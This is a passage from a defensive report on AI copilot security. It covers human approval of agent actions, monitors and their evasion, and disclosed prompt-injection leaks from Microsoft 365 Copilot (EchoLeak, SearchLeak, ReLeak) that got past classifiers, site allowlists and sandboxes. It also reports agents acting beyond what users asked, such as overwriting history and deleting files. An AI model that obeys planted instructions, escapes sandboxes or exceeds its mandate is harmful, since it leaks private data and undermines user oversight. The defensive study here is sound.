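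The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
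| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

People caught only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those that it blocked, which limited how much they could add to it. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

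Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline reflects approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request after approving many others. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking less often would probably help, but it wouldn't be enough by itself.

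These figures call for caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and no employer to answer to. Someone about to delete rows from their own company's customer database might read the prompt more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison covers only the mistake of approving harmful ones.

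The dangerous command was probably also easier to spot than one in a real attack, because the researchers inserted it without changing the work around it. An attentive tester had a good chance of seeing that it didn't belong, whereas an attacker would try to make the request look like the next step. The biggest uncertainty in applying the results to an office copilot is the type of request. A question about sending a file to a named person is easier to read than a shell command, although the report.csv example shows that it may not be easier to judge.

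The classifier did worse in an earlier test, which Anthropic describes in its article on how it built auto mode. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what an employee had asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

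A person has an advantage here because they know what they meant. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Careful review is therefore valuable, but the experiment suggests that most people don't do it.

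### Yan's test of rules set in advance

If people approve too much when a request interrupts their work, they might do better by deciding in advance which requests to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Their tasks resembled office work more than shell commands do.

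Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had assigned, and seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond those tasks. The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants used one of three systems:

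- **Approval of each action:** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** A language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant.
- **Rules set in advance:** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

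| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between the actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimates that people who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

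The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participant during the task. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When an "ask" rule applied, the participant usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

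Reading private information is the clearest case. None of the assigned tasks required it, so choosing "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without interfering with any task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was reasonable, since they didn't know what the day's tasks would require, but it set no firm limit.

It is harder to explain why people with rules approved actions so much more often when a prompt did appear. Part of the difference could come from selection, because the most cautious participants had chosen "never" for some categories and so had fewer prompts to refuse. But selection can't explain the overall result, since the 39.6% figure already includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. People may also have relaxed because they felt their rules were protecting them. Yan's experiment can't test that explanation, although participants in all three groups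 reported a strong sense of control.

The study was only a short simulation, with no real money or data at stake. Yan first assigned participants at random but then recruited extra people for the rules group alone, although the result was similar in the original random sample. Yan also counted any action the task didn't require as overreach, even if the participant would have liked it, so overreach was not always harmful. When participants had to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad of the help.

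### Why the two experiments agree only in part

Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved each action, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. They had the advantage of prompts that described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. They also answered only 18 prompts, seven of which called for a refusal, so they had frequent reminders that the agent could go too far. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 harmless ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered most.

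The two studies also tested automated review. Anthropic's classifier did far better than people, while Yan's participants did slightly worse with automated review than without it. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Yan's reviewing model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, and a person approved every one that went ahead.

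If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions that the tasks required. Anthropic's classifier usually blocks such actions instead of referring them, and Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

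Both experiments therefore suggest that a model can pick out questionable actions better than most users do. They do not show whether the system should block such an action or ask the user to confirm it. Blocking protects better but prevents some legitimate work, whereas asking preserves the user's choice but depends on the user's attention, which was lacking in both studies.

Yan's results also show that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. People with automated review answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but were no stricter about the overreach. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop.

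### What happens in ordinary use

Records from systems in everyday use show how people behave when the work is their own. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little about how carefully they review the prompts, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they are clearly willing to push back when they have something substantial to judge. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so it doesn't follow that people would catch 39% of malicious plans.

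Users' settings give better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without confirmation. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. About 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A company that relies on confirmation as a safeguard therefore needs to control who can turn it off.

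Developers report the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything.

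These are self-reports from volunteers, so respondents probably sound more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% success rate in Anthropic's experiment. Nearly 59% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information. Most of them were probably thinking of coding agents, but a workplace copilot needs access to email from the start.

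Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) studied 400 people who regularly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

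An alternative explanation is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, but better code would also need fewer comments.

None of these records shows whether careless approval leads to harm. Anthropic studied this using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

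This is useful evidence from real work, but the two groups may not be comparable. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen to approve actions manually because their work was riskier. The sessions came only from people who had agreed to share their data. The safety systems may also have flagged different things in the two modes. For instance, if they flagged dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked, those sessions would lower the auto mode percentage without any change in the harm done. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

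Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Agents overwrote source files, erased home directories and leaked passwords. Among the cases where the reports showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

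User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a dense shell script with error handling, and the option to stop asking would have allowed any later command of the same type.

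Public reports can't show how often confirmation prevents damage, because few people file a bug report when an accident is avoided. They do show that review is rarely the only thing that fails. Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a cause in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, and many reports had more than one cause. The model had often made a mistake before the prompt appeared, and the software had done little to help the user notice it.

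### Designs that give people a better chance

The most direct remedy is to show users the consequence of an action before they approve it. Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action awaiting approval and its consequences. In the report.csv case, it would show that the user had allowed only summary totals and that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records behind each statement. A separate monitor compiles these records from what the agent actually did, so a compromised agent can't supply a reassuring explanation.

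They tested the screen on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each of four designs. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. This gave 960 decisions in total:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
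| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Organising the same information around the consequence may have helped further, but this is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and the estimate was imprecise. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

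Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused about one in seven legitimate ones. Unsafe requests would be much rarer at work than in the experiment. If one request in a thousand were unsafe, a reviewer with the same error rates would refuse about 142 legitimate requests for each unsafe one that arrived. Few employees would keep refusing that much legitimate work, so they would probably become more lenient and miss more attacks.

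The experiment also assumed that the monitor's statements were correct. In separate tests without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). Its detection rate for violations spread over several steps fell from 86.2% to 75.0% when the attacks were adapted to it. When the monitor misses a violation, the user will see a reassuring screen, which may be worse than one that explains nothing. When the system used the monitor to block actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out 6 unsafe actions in 120 attempts, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor should block clear violations and people should judge cases where it lacks evidence.

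This division of work would also limit fatigue by reducing the number of requests. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are quick to check. They found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, presumably because a warning makes the system look well protected. A small notice beside a copilot's answer could therefore do more harm than good.

A copilot could further reduce confirmation requests by learning from what the user has approved before. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer a rule that covers only that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a real preference. Yan's proposal partly addresses this by requiring the user to confirm the new rule, but a tired user might approve that too.

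A copilot can also replace many small decisions with one larger one by asking the user to approve a whole plan. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans seriously, although no one has tested whether they notice malicious steps. Plan approval suits a design such as CaMeL, which keeps to its original plan. In an ordinary copilot, a hidden instruction could change the actions after the user has approved them. Even with CaMeL, a plan to send the supplier's invoice total to finance would look correct whether the total turned out to be £8,400 or £84,000.

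The user could instead review the finished work, as long as the system can still undo it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent sees which files each command affected and can return to an earlier state if something has gone wrong. YoloFS still requires permission before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone.

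In 11 tests, an ordinary command secretly deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in 10 and prompted the user in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the changes as normal, but the original files were intact and the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often.

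These tests used an automated program in place of a human user, so they don't show whether people would catch the three remaining cases. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues studied were also judging finished work, and their approval rates rose with experience. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to waiting until the end, since an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. But an overlooked mistake does much less harm if the user can still restore the original files.

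An office copilot could apply the same idea by preparing file edits, calendar changes and draft messages for a single review. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel. The copilot could then interrupt the user only before irreversible actions, such as sending a document outside the company or paying a new supplier. The software would have to recognise every such action, including ones that don't look like actions to the user. In a zero-click leak, for example, data leaves the company without any request for confirmation.

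## Leaks demonstrated in deployed copilots

Security researchers have repeatedly made Microsoft 365 Copilot send an organisation's data to an outsider. Published accounts of three cases, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, give enough detail to compare the safeguards that failed. Copilot used the employee's legitimate access in each case, and the data usually left through a service that Microsoft trusted. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

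Most of these leaks used the route described earlier, in which Copilot writes a web address that contains private data and another program sends the data out by loading that address.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. It is a zero-click attack, which means the victim only has to use the product as usual. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker first sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the email along with internal material. The email contained an instruction to put the most sensitive information available into the address of an image. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it loaded the image and sent the information out with the request.

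Microsoft had several safeguards against this kind of attack, and all of them failed:

- An injection classifier screened incoming text. It missed the email because the instructions seemed to be meant for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI.
- A filter removed links and images that pointed to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It didn't recognise some of the less common ways of writing them.
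- A content security policy, which is a list of sites that a browser may contact, blocked images from the attacker's site. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker could use it as a relay.
- Copilot normally names the sources of its answers. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

Aim Labs first found a relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers then found one in Teams that required no action from the employee. The list of approved sites that Ravia published has more than two dozen addresses, most of them Microsoft's. A list like this protects data only if an attacker cannot use any of the services on it to contact other sites.

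The attacker could reach anything Copilot had loaded for the conversation, including the chat history and any emails and files it had retrieved. This is less than the employee could open, but the model would pick out the most sensitive part for the attacker.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first partial fixes to April 2025 and the full fix to May, about four months after Aim Labs reported the flaw. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim Security published the details on 11 June, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported them the same day. The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

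Ravia also writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Tighter permissions limited how much data could leak, but customers couldn't fix the vulnerability themselves. EchoLeak illustrates why secure-by-design guidance puts the responsibility on the vendor.

### SearchLeak

Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. It affected Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's emails, meetings and files. The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which phishing filters had little reason to block.

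*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes three weaknesses that the attack combined. The first was that a link to the search page could contain a query, which Copilot treated as an instruction and ran as soon as the page opened. The attacker could therefore write the request that Copilot ran for the employee.

The attack also got past a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answers into plain text to make it harmless. The safeguard ran only after the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the attacker's image.

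The last weakness was the list of approved sites, which included Bing. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users give it, so it could relay the request to the attacker. Bing was already on the list that Ravia had published a year earlier, so after EchoLeak Microsoft had still not removed every service that could act as a relay.

The attacker could make Copilot search anything the employee had access to, including emails, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Taler's published example extracts only the subject line of one email, but that can still be serious because some subject lines contain login codes.

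Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and fixed it on its own servers, according to The Next Web. Taler doesn't say when Varonis reported it, so the time to fix is unknown. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports of attackers using the flaw.

SearchLeak's severity ratings are inconsistent. Microsoft called it critical under its own system but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A security team that ranks flaws by a single score could easily underestimate one like this.

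### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts.

All three attacks began with an email that Copilot processed during a normal request, and Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the researchers as saying Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. Nasr and colleagues had found that the same disguise worked against many filters and specially trained models. Copilot didn't ask the employee for approval before the data left.

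The three attacks differed in how they got the data out:

| Route | Safeguard that failed | Patched in 2026 | Days from report to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing loaded an image address that Copilot had put in its answer | The browser's list of approved sites | 15 November | 87–109 |
| A Microsoft background service loaded an address in a file that Copilot had created | The browser's list didn't apply to Microsoft's servers | 11 November | 83–105 |
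| Copilot ran code that connected directly to the attacker's server | The network isolation around the code | 17 September | 28–50 |

The last column gives ranges because Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* dates the three reports only to between 29 July and 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico say Bing relayed the data in the image attack, while TechRadar says Teams did.

The file attack worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, and the background service could send the data out even after the employee had finished the conversation. An employee watching the chat closely might not have seen anything happen.

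The code attack defeated a sandbox, a closed environment where Copilot runs programs. Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. According to TechRadar, this restriction depended on settings that code inside the sandbox could remove. The restriction therefore failed the requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

Each attack could expose emails, documents, financial information and anything else the employee had permission to access. The researchers said the routes could be combined in one attack, but they did not demonstrate this. Cato was not aware of any affected customers.

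When Cato published its findings, only the sandbox flaw, CVE-2026-78501, had a full public record, with a severity score of 8.6. The other two, CVE-2026-124115 and CVE-2026-124132, were reserved but had no published details. Customers had to rely on the researchers' account to learn what went wrong.

The researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Even so, the image attack closely resembles EchoLeak. In both, a disguised email got past the classifier, Copilot put private data into an image address, and a trusted service passed the data on.

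### Related flaws

Rubrik, another data security company, found a different way out of Copilot's code sandbox. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* describes the attack, called ChatMate. The victim uploaded a document containing hidden instructions. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the server layer beneath it did, and a flaw in Microsoft's cloud software let code escape to that layer. The attacker could then send requests to the victim's Copilot and read the answers, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document.

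Rubrik reported ChatMate in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward. Within a few months, Cato reported another sandbox flaw. Ori Lahav, one of Rubrik's researchers, attributed the ChatMate escape to an environment that exposed more to attack than it needed to. Least privilege therefore applies to the environment a copilot runs in as well as to the files it can open.

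Varonis also found that two flaws, Reprompt and CoSnitch, let attackers use a link to run their instructions in the consumer version of Copilot, according to Taler and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

The underlying problem extends beyond Microsoft. When Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. He calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

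### Which designs would have stopped the leaks

The table below gives the probable effect of each practice if it had worked as intended. These effects are inferences from how the attacks operated, because no one has run the attacks against copilots built this way.

| Leak | Least privilege for the employee | Isolation of outside text | Control of outward channels | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
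| EchoLeak and the ReLeak image attack | Less data exposed | Would stop it if a separate model read each email and could return only narrow answers | Would stop it if no program automatically loaded addresses written by the model | Little help, since displaying an answer doesn't look like an action |
| SearchLeak | Less data exposed | No help, since the attacker's text arrived as the employee's request | Would stop it under the same rule | Could stop it if Copilot showed the request and waited before running it |
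| ReLeak file attack | Less data exposed | Would stop it if the email couldn't affect the contents of the file | Would stop it if background services followed the same rule | Limited help, since creating a file looks routine |
| ReLeak code attack | Less data exposed | Would stop it if the email couldn't affect what code Copilot ran | Would stop it if the network blocked the connection from outside the sandbox | Limited help, since few employees can judge code |

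#### Least privilege

These attacks could pass every permission check because the employee was entitled to see the data. Tighter permissions would have reduced the damage, which is why ThaiCERT recommends that administrators review access rights. But they would not have stopped the leaks, since even an employee with tightly restricted access has some confidential email.

Least privilege could have stopped EchoLeak if Microsoft had applied it to the email as well as the employee. Ravia calls the attack an "LLM scope violation" because text from an outsider directed the model to the organisation's private data. Reddy and Gujral suggest Copilot leave outside emails out of its searches unless the employee asks for them. This is a milder version of the rule that a model should have no more privileges than whoever wrote its input. Its drawback is that many ordinary questions, such as when a supplier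 will deliver, depend on both outside emails and internal records.

#### Isolation

Isolation would have worked best against the attacks that began with an email. If a separate model had read the EchoLeak email, it would have had no internal data to put into a web address. But it would also have needed to return its findings in a narrow format, so that it couldn't pass the email's instruction to the copilot.

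Progent and the normal form of FIDES would have missed EchoLeak because they check tool calls, but Copilot leaked the data through its answer.

SearchLeak is harder to stop with isolation because CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all trust the employee's request, and in SearchLeak the attacker wrote that request. CaMeL would have started from the attacker's instruction and could have made a plan to carry it out. Systems like this need to detect that the text came from a link and treat it as untrusted until the employee accepts it.

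#### Control of outward channels

Controlling outward channels would have been the most direct way to stop all of these leaks. Microsoft already had such controls, but each one left a gap. The link filter missed some formats. The list of approved sites restricted where the browser could connect, but not what Bing or Teams did after the browser contacted them. In SearchLeak, the check on Copilot's answer ran too late.

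These safeguards were mostly fixed rules, the kind David C prefers to filters. EchoLeak and SearchLeak show that a fixed rule must still cover every route out and apply before data leaves. This is the same requirement as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

A stronger rule would bar programs from automatically loading any address that the model wrote. Copilot could still display images from a fixed set of stored files, and employees could still open links themselves. Users would lose some web images and previews, but that seems minor compared with the utility that CaMeL and FIDES lost in tests. The rule would have to apply to every service that processes Copilot's output, including those that inspect saved files.

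This rule would not prevent every leak. Aim Labs' first version of EchoLeak used a link that the employee had to click, and some employees would click it. A copilot that can email suppliers or update a shared record also needs outward channels for those features. For these channels, the system would have to check who the recipient is and whether they are allowed to see the data.

Reddy and Gujral assessed, without running experiments, which defences would stop each step of EchoLeak. They expect strict limits on what the browser can load to prevent the final leak, but don't expect marking outside text to do so. Their assessment isn't entirely consistent. They write that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer internal questions, but their table lists a similar restriction as failing to prevent the leak.

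#### Human confirmation

Reddy and Gujral also expect human review to stop EchoLeak, which is probably too optimistic. Copilot could ask an employee before contacting an unfamiliar site, but in EchoLeak the browser contacted Microsoft Teams. The employee would have had to notice private data inside a long address that began with a familiar name. In the experiments on approval prompts, many people missed much clearer warning signs.

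Confirmation is more likely to work against SearchLeak. An employee who clicked a link and found a strange request already typed into the search box might well decide not to run it. The confirmation step would also be a minor inconvenience, because the employee would only have to press a key.

### What these cases can't show

These cases don't show how often copilots leak data, because researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom report how many failed. The number of published flaws also depends on how many people look for them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is widely used and many researchers test it, so a less popular copilot with no published flaws may just have had less scrutiny.

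There is also little evidence about whether criminals used these flaws before Microsoft fixed them. Aim Labs and Cato said they were not aware of affected customers, but a security company can see only part of what happens in other organisations. Microsoft can see more because it has the server records. Abuse would still be hard to spot, because the requests went through Microsoft's own services and, in EchoLeak, the answer didn't mention the email that had caused the leak. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. The absence of known victims is some evidence against widespread abuse, but it can't rule out a few careful attacks.

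Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against the problems they describe. Ravia ends by recommending safeguards that Aim Labs developed. Taler lists salary data and acquisition plans among the information at risk, but the published example extracts an email's subject line. Copilot could search those files, so the larger claim is plausible, but the example doesn't demonstrate it. The flaws themselves are much less doubtful, because Microsoft acknowledged them and issued fixes.

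Known repair times ranged from about one to four months. A fix on Microsoft's servers protects every customer at once, an advantage over software that each customer has to update. But before the fix, customers didn't know about the flaw and, at least with EchoLeak, had no setting that would have blocked it.

### Injections on the public web

Counting injections on the web gives a different kind of evidence, because people outside research teams planted some of them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then checked the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about the subject.

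They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two more search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, so these were not short-lived experiments.

Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted the system's own instructions rather than anybody's private information. The most common purpose was disruption, for example making an AI system produce random numbers. More than 4,000 injections were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content, and about 3,100 were meant to identify automated visitors. Another 1,521 promoted a product, website or person, including 48 that promoted job candidates, like the doctored CV in David C's example.

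Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of plain-text runs and 1.1% of runs that used the page's HTML code. Small models followed it most often, in 8.0% of plain-text runs. Commercial models whose developers don't publish their size followed it in only 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

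Plain text was probably riskier because it lacks the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. A copilot that strips the formatting from an email before passing it to the model could remove the same signs. But recognising an injection didn't always stop it from working, as in six runs the model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These figures can't be used to estimate the risk to a company's mailbox. The search looked for known phrases, so it would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which avoided them. An attacker who wants one company's data also has good reason to email its employees instead of publishing the text on a website. The models in the test had no private data or tools, so the test measured only whether they followed an instruction while writing a summary.

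The threat may also have grown since the search. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't estimate how common they were overall. A comparable count of injections in office email would require access to many private mailboxes, which mail providers such as Microsoft and Google have but outside researchers generally don't.

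## Permissions, labels and default settings in organisations

A copilot answers with the access rights of the employee who asks, so it can overshare without any attacker if those rights are too broad. Organisations can restrict what a copilot can access, but each control leaves gaps, and many have no effect until an administrator configures them.

### How search exposes an old mistake

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, six of whom maintain a spreadsheet of everybody's salary. Three years ago, one of the six wanted to show it to a temporary accountant, couldn't find his name in the sharing menu, and shared its folder with "everyone". The accountant has left, but nobody changed the setting back, so the other 1,994 employees can open a file they shouldn't see.

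Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who can all open a spreadsheet of salaries, but few know it exists. If one employee in a thousand comes across it each year, about two people a year see the salaries. Then the company introduces a copilot. A clerk preparing for her pay review asks what people in her job usually earn, and the copilot searches everything she can open and answers from the spreadsheet. If 5% of employees ask something similar in the first year, about 100 people see salary data. These rates are invented, but they show how exposure could grow fifty-fold while the permissions stay the same.

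### The employee's access and the copilot's access

The company can correct this mistake by restricting the folder to the six people who need it. This applies least privilege to employees, and it stops the clerk from getting the file through the copilot or in any other way.

Restricting a salary spreadsheet to six people doesn't stop a copilot from reading it when one of those six is using the copilot. Suppose the human resources (HR) manager asks for a summary of a supplier's email about a training course, and the email contains a hidden instruction to find salaries. The copilot has the access needed to carry out that instruction, because the manager needs the spreadsheet for her job. The same risk arises with people in finance, legal departments and executive offices, who have good reasons to open the most sensitive files.

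Applying least privilege to the copilot itself would mean limiting its access to what each task needs, as Progent's rules do. Microsoft gives customers less precise controls, which block Copilot from certain sites, files or emails whatever the employee is doing. Copilot then has fewer rights than its user, which protects the spreadsheet from a malicious email. However, the HR manager also can't ask it to compare salaries across departments, which she might reasonably want to do.

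### What each control blocks

#### Access rights

Correcting access rights is the most thorough remedy for oversharing, because it applies to every program and not only to the copilot. It's also slow, since somebody has to decide who should be able to open each folder, and often only the people who use it know.

Microsoft's *Empowering our employees with generative AI while keeping the company secure* (2024) describes how the company removes outdated records from places such as SharePoint, its document storage service, and periodically asks people to confirm that they have done so. This also makes wrong answers less likely, since the copilot has fewer old documents to draw on.

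Setting the right permissions on a file doesn't restrict access to copies of it. If somebody emailed a salary spreadsheet to a department head last year, anyone with access to that mailbox can read the copy there.

#### Restricted search

An organisation that can't correct its permissions quickly can hide whole sites from the copilot in the meantime. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot and is available to every organisation with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences.

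Hiding the site could be a sensible first step for the salary folder, because the clerk's question would no longer bring up the spreadsheet. But it wouldn't correct the site's permissions, so she could still open the file if a colleague sent her the link. It would also hide harmless documents on the same site, such as the holiday policy, which employees might well ask a copilot about.

#### Sensitivity labels

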